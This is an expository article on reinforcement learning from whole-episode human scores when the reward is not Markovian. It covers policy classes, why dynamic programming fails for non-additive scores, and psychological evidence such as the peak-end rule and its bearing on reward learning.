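# Learning a policy from whole-episode human scores when the reward is not Markovian

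## What does it mean to reward a whole episode instead of single steps?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, which leads to a new state. In the textbook version, the agent receives a number called the reward after every step and tries to maximize the total. For example, a robot learning to walk can earn a reward at each step in proportion to how far it has moved forward.

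Many tasks come with no such numbers, so a person has to judge the behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes three things a person can judge: a single step, a segment of a few steps, or a whole episode, which is one complete attempt at the task. To judge a whole episode, the person watches it from beginning to end and gives it one score.

The usual argument for rewarding whole episodes is that people can judge a finished task more easily than the steps that led to it. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, give the example of a robot folding a pile of clothes. It is unclear what reward a particular movement of the gripper deserves, but anyone can see at the end whether the clothes are folded. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory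 Feedback*, add that a person asked to score every moment of a car journey may refuse or take too long to be useful. They also worry that asking for so many ratings biases them, because users who must rate every screen of an interface lose patience and start to rate it lower.

Labelling every step also takes more work, roughly in proportion to the length of the task. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) estimates that step labels for a language model's solutions to the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, take four times as much work as outcome labels, because a solution has about four steps. By the same arithmetic, step labels for a fifty-step task would take fifty times as much work as an outcome label. Roboticists already use outcome labels. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, trained a robot to fold laundry, assemble boxes and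 make espresso, using a reward based on a label for each episode that recorded how the attempt turned out.

Short pieces of an episode are sometimes easier to rate than the whole, though. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) think that raters of a long drive do better when they score short pieces, such as one intersection or one parking manoeuvre. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that one score for a long episode may reveal little about which part was good. The case for episode scores is strongest when the task leaves a result that someone can inspect, like the folded clothes.

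### The coin task

For example, in a task from *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025), an agent moves on an 8-by-8 grid where some cells are walls. It should collect three coins and then reach a goal cell, while avoiding a danger cell that it can never leave once it enters.

The **state** is the cell where the agent stands, and the **actions** are up, down, left and right. The **transition probabilities** are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. Here, the agent reaches the cell it aimed for with probability 0.91 and slips to each of the other three neighbouring cells with probability 0.03. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps, the **horizon** H, which is 50 here. The **trajectory**, written τ, is the full record of one episode, alternating between cells and actions from the first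 cell to the cell reached after the fiftieth action.

At the end, the rater gives the trajectory an **episode score**, a whole number from 0 to K−1. An agent that ends in the danger cell gets 0. Otherwise each coin adds a level, and an agent that has all three coins and stands on the goal gets the top score. Elahi and colleagues ran the task with K = 4 and with K = 6. Six levels are enough to give each outcome its own score: 0 for danger, 1 for no coins, 2 to 4 for one to three coins, and 5 for three coins and the goal. With four levels, some outcomes must share a score.

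The rater in these experiments was a program that used seven numbers to describe each trajectory: the final distance to the goal and to the danger cell, whether the agent ended on either of them, and whether it had picked up each coin. This list is a **feature map**, φ(τ). The program then drew a score at random, with probabilities that depended on φ(τ), so the same trajectory could get a 3 one time and a 4 the next. The reward of a trajectory, R(τ), is the average score it would receive over many ratings.

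A **policy**, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may be random, giving each action a probability. The policy and the transition probabilities together determine the probability of every trajectory, which is the product of the probabilities of the starting cell, the first action, the second cell, and so on to the end. The **expected score** of the policy is the average of R(τ) over all trajectories, weighted by these probabilities. Learning means finding a policy with a high expected score when the agent knows R only through the scores it has received.

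### A delayed total is not the same as a score for the whole

Two quite different problems fit the description "one number at the end of the episode".

In the problem that Efroni and colleagues study, every pair of state and action has its own average reward r(s, a), as in the textbook version, but the agent sees only which states and actions occurred and the total reward for the episode. A reward of this form is **additive**, or Markovian, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on only one step. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) give examples of additive quantities in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, including the distance a robot runs and the time a journey takes.

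An agent that sees only the total reward at the end of an episode has less information than one that sees the reward for each step, but the best policy is the same. The agent can also work out the rewards for individual steps by comparing episodes. Suppose there is no noise, and one episode consists of steps x and y and totals 0.5, while another consists of step x twice and totals 0.6. Then x is worth 0.3 and y is worth 0.2.

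Chatterji and colleagues do not assume that per-step rewards exist. Their rater labels each trajectory good or bad, with a probability that may depend on everything in the trajectory, and the agent tries to earn as many good labels as it can. Elahi and colleagues keep this setting but replace the two labels with K levels. The reward R is now **trajectory-level**, meaning that it is a function of the whole trajectory τ and need not be a sum of per-step rewards.

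In the coin task, a sum of per-step rewards can fail to match the episode's score. If entering a coin's cell earns 1, an agent that steps on and off that cell ten times earns 10, although it has picked up only one coin. No other fixed reward for that cell works, because only the first visit should count. Ren and colleagues note that a reward on whole episodes is in general non-Markovian, and that additivity is a further assumption about the task.

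Researchers sometimes conflate learning from the sum of an episode's rewards with learning from an episode score that has no underlying Markovian reward. Cassel and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, list Chatterji and colleagues among the works in which the agent "only observes the sum of rewards". But Chatterji and colleagues write that they assume no underlying Markovian reward, and that this is how their work differs from that of Efroni and colleagues.

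The distinction between rewarding episodes and rewarding steps is not always sharp, because a good-or-bad label for a whole episode can depend on a hidden sum of step rewards. Suppose each trajectory has a hidden total x, and the rater labels it "good" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape and equals 0.5 at x = 0. Du and colleagues use the labels to estimate the hidden rewards and then maximise the expected total, while Chatterji and colleagues maximise the probability of the label "good". Du and colleagues observe that the best policy for the label may have to depend on the past because the logistic function is nonlinear, whereas the best policy for the total never has to.

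To see why, suppose the agent is at its last step and can choose between a safe action that adds nothing to the total and a gamble that adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability.

- If the total so far is +2, the safe action gives a good label with probability 0.88 and the gamble with probability 0.74.
- If the total so far is −2, the safe action gives 0.12 and the gamble 0.26.

To earn good labels, an agent should play safe when it is ahead and gamble when it is behind, even if the state and step are the same. If the agent is instead maximizing its expected total, either choice is equally good, because the gamble adds zero on average in both cases.

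The right objective depends on what the label means. If "good" is a noisy measure of something that accumulates, such as comfort over a long drive, the policy should maximise the total. If "good" means that the clothes are folded, the label itself is the goal, and a hidden total doesn't matter.

### Non-Markovian relative to which state?

"Non-Markovian" describes a reward together with a choice of state, rather than a task or a rater. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook makes the same point about the Markov property in general, calling it a restriction "not on the decision process, but on the state". For the property to hold, the state must include everything from the past that still affects the future.

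In the coin task, the state is only a position, so it doesn't record which coins the agent has. Adding that information removes the difficulty, because all seven numbers in φ(τ) can then be read from the last state. The score becomes an ordinary additive reward that is zero until the final step. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) describes the general case, in which rewarding only the first time something happens requires adding just one bit to the state to record whether it has already happened. The paper also gives the example of a care robot that should ensure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. There the state would need to include the time since the last pill.

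In the gambling example, the missing item is the total so far. This item varies by task, and with a human rater, possibly nobody knows what it is. Practitioners often assume that nothing is missing. Amin and colleagues say in a footnote that they treat the robot's current observation as a valid Markovian state, which they describe as a common simplification that is not true in general.

There is always one state that works, namely the complete history of the episode. The trouble is the number of histories.

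### Three classes of policy

Policies differ in how much of the episode they may use. A **stationary Markovian policy** looks at the current state and nothing else. A **time-dependent Markovian policy** also looks at the step number. A **history-dependent policy** may use everything that has happened since the episode began. (Authors often write just "Markovian policy". Elahi and colleagues mean the stationary kind by it, Du and colleagues the time-dependent kind.)

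Suppose one of the coins lies at the end of a dead-end corridor and the goal lies outside. Under a stationary policy, the agent chooses its direction in a corridor cell in the same way whether it is entering or leaving. If the policy always points inwards, the agent gets the coin and stays there. If the policy picks a direction at random, the agent wanders. A time-dependent policy can send the agent inwards up to step 20 and outwards from then on, which works as long as the agent does not slip too often and fall behind schedule. A history-dependent policy can turn the agent round when it has the coin.

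That flexibility has a price, which one can count for the grid with its 64 cells, 4 actions and 50 steps.

| Policy class | What the action may depend on | Size for the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary Markovian | current cell | 64 × 4 = 256 action probabilities |
| Time-dependent Markovian | current cell and step number | 64 × 4 × 50 = 12,800 action probabilities |
| History-dependent | everything so far in the episode | up to (64 × 4)^49, about 10^118, pasts at step 50 |

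The last row follows from the definition of a history. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) writes the set of possible histories before step h as (S × A)^(h−1), which contains every sequence of h−1 state-action pairs. At step 50, a history has 49 pairs, each with 256 possible values.

This is a loose upper limit, because most of those sequences include impossible jumps across the board. From a given starting cell, with four actions and at most four next cells at each step, there are at most 16^49 possible histories, or about 10^59. No computer can store a table of that size either, so in practice a history-dependent policy has to work from a summary of the past.

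Each class contains the one before it, so the best expected score never falls as the policy sees more. The **policy-class gap** is the expected score of the best history-dependent policy minus that of the best policy in the smaller class. Elahi and colleagues define their target as the best policy of any kind and acknowledge that it may be non-Markovian. Their practical algorithm searches only stationary policies, which have 256 adjustable numbers for the grid.

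That restriction is stronger than the problem of the unseen past would suggest, because it also stops the policy from using the step number. The step number can matter even with an additive reward. With three steps left, an agent cannot reach a large reward ten cells away, so a small one in the next cell is worth taking. At the start of the episode, heading for the large reward may be better. For this reason, Efroni and colleagues let their policies depend on the step number even though their reward is additive.

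## Why does dynamic programming fail when the reward depends on the whole episode?

Dynamic programming is the standard way to compute a best policy for an agent that knows the transition probabilities and the rewards. It starts at the last step of the episode, where only one action is left to choose, and works backwards, storing one number for each state and step. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues call the additivity of the objective "a central structural assumption". Deriving the method shows where it uses this assumption, and so which part fails when the reward is a score for the whole episode.

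### The recursion for an additive reward

Gammelli and colleagues work through a small example that minimises cost instead of maximising reward. A robot has to travel from point a to point h, and getting as far as point e has cost 11. From e it can go straight to h at a cost of 8, or take a detour through two other points at a cost of 2 + 3 + 2 = 7. The detour is better, with a total of 18 against 19. The 11 appears in both totals, so it doesn't affect the choice, and the detour would still be better if getting to e had cost 500.

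The same argument applies in general. Suppose the agent is in state s at step h and has already earned a total reward of C. Whatever plan it follows for the rest of the episode, its expected total is C plus the expected reward from step h onwards. Three facts turn this into a recursion.

1. C is the same for every plan, so the plan with the highest expected total is also the plan with the highest expected remainder.
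2. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. What a plan will earn from here on therefore doesn't depend on how the agent got to s, and the best expected remainder is a single number for each state and step. Call it V(h, s).
3. The remainder is this step's reward plus whatever follows, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. If the next state is s′, the best that can follow is V(h+1, s′), by the same two arguments one step later.

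Put together, these give the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(h, s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(h+1, s′) ]

The sum runs over all next states s′, and V is zero after the last step. Since the right-hand side uses only values from one step later, a program can fill in the table of values from the end of the episode to the beginning. The action that gives the maximum is the best action in that state at that step. Together, these actions form a time-dependent Markovian policy, and no history-dependent policy can do better than it. For the 8-by-8 grid with 50 steps, the table has 64 × 50 = 3,200 values, and computing each one means comparing four actions.

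The second fact is about the world, so it holds whatever the rater does. But the first fact, that reward already earned is a constant and cannot change which continuation is best, need not hold for an episode score.

### A signal and a corridor

For example, an episode might have two steps. In the first, a light shows red or blue, each with probability 1/2, and the agent's only action is to walk on. In the second, the agent is in a corridor, which is the same state whichever colour the light showed, and picks a colour. The rater scores the episode 1 if the pick matches the light and 0 if it doesn't.

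| | Agent picks red | Agent picks blue |
|---|---|---|
| Light was red | 1 | 0 |
| Light was blue | 0 | 1 |

Dynamic programming would start by computing the value of each pick in the corridor. But picking red is worth 1 after a red light and 0 after a blue one, and the corridor state doesn't record the light's color. So a pick has no single value there, and the corridor has no single best action.

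No additive reward gives the same scores either. With an additive reward, each score would be a number for the light plus a number for the pick. The two matching episodes would then have the same total score as the two mismatched ones, because each pair contains both lights once and both picks once. But the matching episodes' scores add up to 2, and the mismatched episodes' scores add up to 0.

In the corridor, a Markovian policy must pick red with the same probability p whichever colour the light was. It is right with probability p when the light was red and 1 − p when it was blue, so its expected score is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, whatever p is. Knowing the step number doesn't help, because the agent is always in the corridor at step 2. A history-dependent policy can pick the colour it saw and score 1, so the policy-class gap is ½.

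Storing an average score over pasts does not generally make the recursion work, because the average depends on what the agent did earlier. In this example the average is 1/2 for either pick. But if the agent chooses the colour at step 1, by walking through a red door or a blue door into the same corridor, the average score for picking red is the probability that it came through the red door. A backward pass reaches the corridor before it has determined which door the agent takes, so it doesn't have that probability.

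In the version with doors, a Markovian policy can score 1 by always taking the red door and then picking red. A policy that ignores the past may score less than one that remembers it. Separately, even when it scores just as well, the corridor has no value from which a backward recursion could start.

### Which scores allow a backward recursion?

Dynamic programming fails in the corridor because the past changes the ranking of the continuations. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) rules this out with an axiom called memorylessness. If an agent starting in a state prefers one continuation to another, where either may be random, it must have the same preference after every past that leads to that state. In the paper's running example, as in the corridor, two routes meet in one state and then divide again. Without the axiom, an agent in the shared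 state may have to remember its route to know which branch it prefers.

The axiom turns out to fix the form of the score. Assume that the agent compares random outcomes by their expected score. Then, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove, memorylessness holds exactly when one can write the score u as

u(step, then rest) = r(step) + m(step) · u(rest)

where r is any number and m is a positive number, both of which depend only on the one step. (In an episode of fixed length, the step number counts as part of the state.) This takes two numbers for each possible transition, instead of one number for each possible trajectory.

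The proof uses a classical fact about expected utility. If two scoring rules rank all random outcomes the same way, they can differ only in their zero point and unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. So if the past doesn't change the ranking of continuations, it can only shift or rescale their scores.

Ren and Xie (2026) derive the same form from computational considerations in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They consider scores built backwards from the end of the episode, combining each step's reward with the score of the later steps. A Bellman table stores only the average score of the later steps, which is enough only if averaging before combining gives the same result as averaging afterwards, whatever the distribution of later scores. Only a straight-line dependence on the later score guarantees this. If the slope of the line is between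 0 and 1, they prove that the backward recursion finds the best Markovian policy.

A plain **sum** passes the test with m = 1 at every step, since the past only shifts the score.

A score that requires **every step to succeed** passes too. Let each step's reward be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let the score be the product, so that a single failure makes the whole episode worth 0. Suppose the agent can go left, with a 0.9 chance of finishing the rest without a failure, or right, with a 0.7 chance. With a clean record, left is better. After a failure, both are worth 0, and left is still as good as anything else. The agent can therefore always act as if its record were clean. The Bellman equation becomes

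V(h, s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(h+1, s′) ]

with V equal to 1 after the last step, and V(h, s) is now the best available probability of finishing without a failure from here on. Strictly speaking, a failure multiplies the rest by zero, which the positive m of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh excludes. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) widens the axiom to cover this case: an event may either preserve the ranking of what follows or make all continuations equally good. The recursion does presuppose that the agent knows which steps count as successes. Learning that from one label per episode can take a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H, as Ren and Xie show.

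The recursion would fail if a step could contribute a negative factor, such as −1, to the product. After one such step, the agent would want the product of the remaining factors to be as low as possible, so the ranking of its options would be reversed.

Dynamic programming also fails when the score is a **threshold on a sum**. Suppose the rater calls an episode good if its total is at least 3. At the last step, the agent can take a safe action that adds 1, or a gamble that adds 2 or nothing with equal probability. If the total so far is 2, the safe action guarantees a good label, while the gamble earns one only half the time. If the total so far is 1, the safe action can't earn a good label, but the gamble still does half the time. The best action therefore depends on the total so far.

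| Total before the last step | Safe action | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The best action differs between the two rows, even though the state and the step can be the same. The logistic label caused a milder version of this problem. It arises only because actions have random results. If every result were deterministic, the agent could maximise its total, because a higher total never turns a good episode into a bad one.

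The coin task fails the test too, because walking to a coin is worthwhile only for an agent that doesn't have it yet.

### Maxima, ranges and other aggregates

Researchers have also built Bellman equations for scores that don't have the form r + m · u. In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the fact that a program can compute many summaries of a list of rewards one reward at a time if it keeps a few statistics. The maximum requires only the highest reward, the range requires the highest and lowest, and the variance requires the number of rewards, their sum and the sum of their squares. Tang and colleagues store these statistics for each state in place of a single value and derive a generalised Bellman equation for them.

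When nothing is random, this equation correctly evaluates any policy that depends only on the state. Finding the best policy requires a stronger condition. Dynamic programming keeps only one continuation from each state, so that continuation must be the best one regardless of how the episode reached that state.

When an episode is scored by its maximum reward in a deterministic environment, earlier rewards can't reverse the ranking of two continuations. Suppose one continuation has a peak reward of 5 and another a peak of 8. An earlier reward of 10 makes them equally good, but no earlier reward makes the first one better.

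A backward pass can fail when the objective is the range, which is the largest reward minus the smallest. Suppose an agent wants the widest range and has two continuations, one with rewards 0 and 3 and one with rewards 5 and 7. Their ranges are 3 and 2, so a backward pass keeps the first. But if the reward just before was 0, the whole episode has a range of 3 with the first continuation and 7 with the second. Tang and colleagues state their optimality equation for a policy that is best from every state at once. No such policy exists here, because the best choice for an episode that starts at this state is the wrong choice for one that started a step earlier. Their equation therefore does not guarantee that a backward pass will find the best policy for every aggregate that has a recursive formula.

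When outcomes are random, dynamic programming fails even if an episode's score is just its maximum. For example, one continuation might be certain to contain a peak of 5, while another has an equal chance of a peak of 8 or 0.

- If the highest reward so far is 0, the certain continuation gives an expected maximum of 5 and the risky one gives 4.
- If the highest reward so far is 5, the certain continuation still gives 5, but the risky one gives 8 or 5, which is 6.5 on average.

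If an episode's score is its highest reward, an agent that has already received a 5 loses nothing by gambling. A table that stores only the average highest reward of each continuation misses this, because the agent needs to compare each possible outcome with 5 before averaging, not after. According to Tang and colleagues, an early method by Quah and Quek (2006) made this mistake and in effect maximised the highest expected reward, when it was supposed to maximise the expected highest reward. Later methods instead added extra variables to the state.

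For random environments, Tang and colleagues replace the statistics in each state with their full probability distribution. They can then evaluate a policy, but finding the best one requires a theory of how to rank these distributions, which they leave to future work. They still test the method on problems that the theory doesn't fully cover. In one experiment, an agent divides money among investments to maximise the Sharpe ratio, the average return relative to its variability. Over five runs, its ratio in the test period averaged 1.12, against 0.48 for the better of two earlier methods. The standard deviations were 0.92 and 0.79, so the results are weak evidence that the method is better, and they cannot show that it found the best policy.

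### The whole history as the state

Treating the whole history as the state restores the recursion for any score. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, define such an "extended MDP". (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the textbook setting with Markovian transitions and rewards.) Each state of the extended MDP is a history of the original process, and each step adds the agent's action and the new original state to the end of that history.

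The transitions are still Markovian, since the probability of the new original state depends only on the last state in the history and the action. The reward can be zero until the episode is complete, and R(τ) at that point. The Bellman equation is then

V(history) = max over a of [ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(history, a, s′) ]

where s is the last state in the history, and V(τ) = R(τ) for a complete trajectory. Nothing in this equation is an approximation. Two different pasts never share an entry in the table, so they cannot disagree about what its value should be.

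In the signal example, the corridor splits into two states, "red light, then corridor" and "blue light, then corridor". The best action is red in the first and blue in the second, and each state has value 1. One step earlier, the average value over the two lights is also 1, which is the score of the best history-dependent policy.

In 1977, David Kreps published two papers on optimality equations for arbitrary scores. The first, *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Criteria, I*, generalises the optimality equations and the standard algorithms to an agent that maximises the expectation of an arbitrary utility function on the sequence of states. The second, *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Criteria, II*, also requires the preferences to be stationary, and examines when stationary and memoryless strategies are then optimal.

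Dynamic programming still has an equation to solve, but the table of values becomes too large. On the grid, each extra step in the episode multiplies the number of entries by up to 16 when the table covers histories, whereas with an additive reward it adds one row of 64 values.

| Steps in the episode | Values for an additive reward | Histories at the last step, at most, from a given starting cell |
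|---|---|---|
| 5 | 320 | 65,536 |
| 10 | 640 | 7 × 10^10 |
| 20 | 1,280 | 8 × 10^22 |
| 50 | 3,200 | 10^59 |

*Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues, 2023) covers rewards that shrink on repetition. In one example, a drone surveys gorilla nests. Flying over a region yields less information if the drone has already covered the area nearby, so the value of a location depends on the route so far. Prajapat and colleagues reject adding all past locations to the state because the number of states would grow exponentially.

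A better algorithm might avoid building the full table for some scores, but probably not for all of them. Mutti and colleagues study an agent whose goal is to visit the states as evenly as possible within a single episode. They prove that finding the best history-dependent policy for this goal is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast general algorithm.

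Some scores can be much easier to handle, because the same actions may be best after many different histories, and those histories can then share an entry. In the corridor, the agent needs to remember only the colour of the light. If the score depends on whether a sum passes a threshold, the agent needs to remember only the total so far.

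## Do people's scores depend on more than a sum of steps?

Neither Chatterji and colleagues nor Elahi and colleagues collected scores from people, so their work doesn't show whether real scores are additive. The most direct evidence comes from psychologists, who have asked people to judge whole experiences since the early 1990s. Researchers in reward learning have added more evidence, though much of it addresses a slightly different question.

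### Remembered pain

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 students to hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The long trial added another 30 seconds in which the water warmed by about one degree, which most students still found unpleasant. When the students chose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 picked the long one, as did 24 of 37 people in a replication.

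If people added up their discomfort second by second, nobody would choose the long trial, because it contains all the pain of the short one plus more. The students' choices seem to have depended on how the long trial ended. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points on a 14-point scale during the extra 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, 5 chose the long trial and 6 chose the short one.

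Kahneman and colleagues explain this by proposing that people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst and last moments, and that its length hardly matters. This is now called the **peak-end rule**. The worst moment was about equally bad in both trials, but the long trial ended better.

These students judged their own pain, whereas someone who scores a robot judges what happened to something else. An earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman, which the 1993 paper summarises, is closer to that situation. Participants saw a series of discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes, and judged the episode as a whole. They thought 2-5-8-4 was much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it only adds five more minutes of discomfort. The peak and the end accounted for 94% of the variance in their judgments, and adding the duration explained only another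 3%.

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested the idea in a randomised trial of 682 patients. For about half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. This reduced average pain in the final minutes to 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 for the other patients. Afterwards, these patients rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 in the other group.

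The trial is weaker evidence against a sum of steps than the cold-water experiment. The longer procedure lasted less than a minute longer on average, and its average pain was slightly lower (3.5 against 3.7), so the total pain was about the same in both groups. The patients therefore didn't prefer more pain to less, and at most they gave the final minutes disproportionate weight.

Across patients in the same trial, average pain during the procedure correlated more strongly with the later rating (0.56) than the worst pain (0.44) or the pain in the last three minutes (0.33) did. The correlation with duration was only 0.10.

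### Does the peak-end rule rule out an additive reward?

The studies above compare episodes of different lengths. In the tasks described so far, every episode has H steps, and the fixed length makes a surprising difference.

When all episodes have the same length H, the average is the total divided by H, so a rater who ignores duration and goes by average pain is additive. A rater who gives extra weight to the ending is also additive, because the reward for a step may depend on the step number, which dynamic programming already takes into account. An average with extra weight on the last moments would even predict that people choose the long cold-water trial.

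The peak is different, because no sum of per-step rewards equals a maximum. Suppose a robot is helping a patient out of bed, and the patient scores the episode by averaging the worst pain and the last pain, so lower is better. If the robot finishes gently, the pain rises to 3 and ends at 2, but if it finishes quickly, the pain rises to 6 and ends at 0.

| Worst pain before the choice | Gentle finish | Quick finish |
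|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |

The gentle finish is better if nothing has hurt so far. If the patient has already felt a 6, the quick finish doesn't raise the peak and has the better ending. The robot therefore has to remember the worst moment, even though nothing in the example is random. It would not have to if the score were the maximum alone.

*Mental effort and discomfort* found that the worst moment of a demanding mental task counted for more than its share of the average. The average, the peak and the end each helped to predict how people later rated the whole task. A meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effects of duration, the beginning or the trend.

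The evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Scharbert et al. (2025) report that some studies of well-being find only a peak effect or only an end effect, and that others find neither after controlling for the average of people's momentary ratings. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes a study of three national samples in which the duration-weighted average over the day best predicted how people rated that day, and people largely ignored how the day ended. The paper suggests that the rule works best for intense experiences, which is a reason to doubt that it applies to someone watching a robot fold laundry. It also describes evidence that the effect fades over several weeks, but this hardly matters when a rater gives the score immediately.

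### Comparisons of short clips

Researchers who learn rewards from people usually show them two short clips and ask which is better. The standard assumption is that people are more likely to choose a clip the more its sum of step rewards exceeds the other's. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that this leaves out where a clip starts and where it leads. In the paper's example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In another, a car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum, because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

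They propose that people judge a clip by its **regret**, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. If V*(s) is the highest total reward that an agent can still collect from state s, then in a deterministic environment

regret = V*(first state) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V*(last state)]

To test this, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and taught them a game in which a van makes deliveries on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks had small effects. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

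Regret predicted these preferences better than the sum did. The average prediction error (cross-entropy) was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for the sum, while guessing would give 0.69. This means the regret model gave the participants' actual choices a probability of about 57%, and the sum model about 54%. Both are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so much of what people chose remained unexplained.

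This is consistent with human judgments being additive, because regret is itself a sum over steps. Each action adds the amount by which it lowers the best total still achievable. Knox and colleagues also point out that the two models coincide when both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the episode and involve no randomness. The first term of the formula is then the same for both clips and V*(last state) is zero, so their regrets differ only through the sum of rewards.

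The experiment shows that people consider what might happen after an unfinished clip ends. *SP3O* (2026) makes a similar point about tasks with a goal, where people may prefer the clip that ends nearer to the goal even if the clips' rewards have equal sums. The experiment provides little evidence about scores for complete episodes, and it was unlikely to reveal a non-additive goal because the participants had learned that the aim was to maximise a sum of dollars. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ask for preferences between whole trajectories to reduce problems caused by a wrong model of human preferences, but their experiments use simulated preferences.

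With about 180 preferences or more, Knox and colleagues learned near-optimal policies using either the sum model or the regret model, although the regret model almost always did slightly better. But they had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the sum model, which did worse than random behaviour without them.

### Scores that depend on earlier episodes

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people's feedback depended on what had happened before the episode began. Participants on Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow cell by the shortest route that avoided some green cells. After every step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to +50 (generous reward).

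The dog's behaviour was in fact fixed in advance. In the first two episodes, the participant's group determined whether the dog walked straight through the green cells ("bad"), took an unnecessary detour ("alright") or took the best route ("good"). In the third episode, every dog took the detour, so all participants saw the same first step.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two episodes | Average feedback for the same step |
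|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

Individual responses varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 20 points in each group, but the "bad" group differed from the other two by a statistically significant amount. People apparently rewarded improvement, scoring a detour higher when the dog used to trample the green cells than when it already knew the best route.

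If people score whole episodes in this way too, the same trajectory would earn a lower score as the agent got better, so there is no fixed function R(τ) to learn. Even a policy conditioned on everything since the start of the episode would lack necessary information. But MacGlashan and colleagues collected feedback on single steps, so this remains a guess about episode scores.

### Reward models with a memory

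Another approach is to test whether a reward model that can remember earlier steps does better than one that can't. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) did this with an LSTM, a neural network that updates an internal summary after every step. In one of the paper's tasks, treasure gives reward only if the agent has already picked up a key, but the state contains only the agent's position. The mean squared error in predicting an episode's total reward was 7.76 for a model that scored each step separately and 0.39 for the paper's best all-round model.

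Early and colleagues generated every label in these experiments with a program they had written to depend on the past. The results show that such a model can recover history dependence where it exists, but they are not evidence that people's scores depend on history.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) did use human labels in *Preference Transformer*, but they provided the labels themselves, comparing between 100 and 1,000 pairs of clips for each dataset. Their model uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to give each step a reward that depends on everything in the clip so far, and then a weight that depends on the whole clip. They trained agents on the learned rewards and measured how well the agents did at the original tasks. The table shows average scores over several datasets in each group, and higher scores are better.

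| Source of the reward | Ant in a maze | Hopping and walking | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of single steps | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| LSTM | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |
| The task's own reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |

The improvement in the maze is large, but I would be slow to credit it to non-additive human judgment.

The LSTM also has a memory, but it did only slightly better than the single-step model in the maze and did worse on the robot arm. The Preference Transformer did well even when a program generated the labels by summing step rewards. Kim and colleagues suspect that access to the past helps it produce a reward that is easier to learn from. A model with a memory can therefore outperform one without it even when the labels are additive.

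The single-step model and the LSTM both did worse with human labels than with the program's labels on some easy tasks, such as hopping and walking. The human labels also often disagreed with the program's, partly because people noticed which way the ant was heading. Knox and colleagues found something similar, and an additive reward can include whether the ant is heading the right way.

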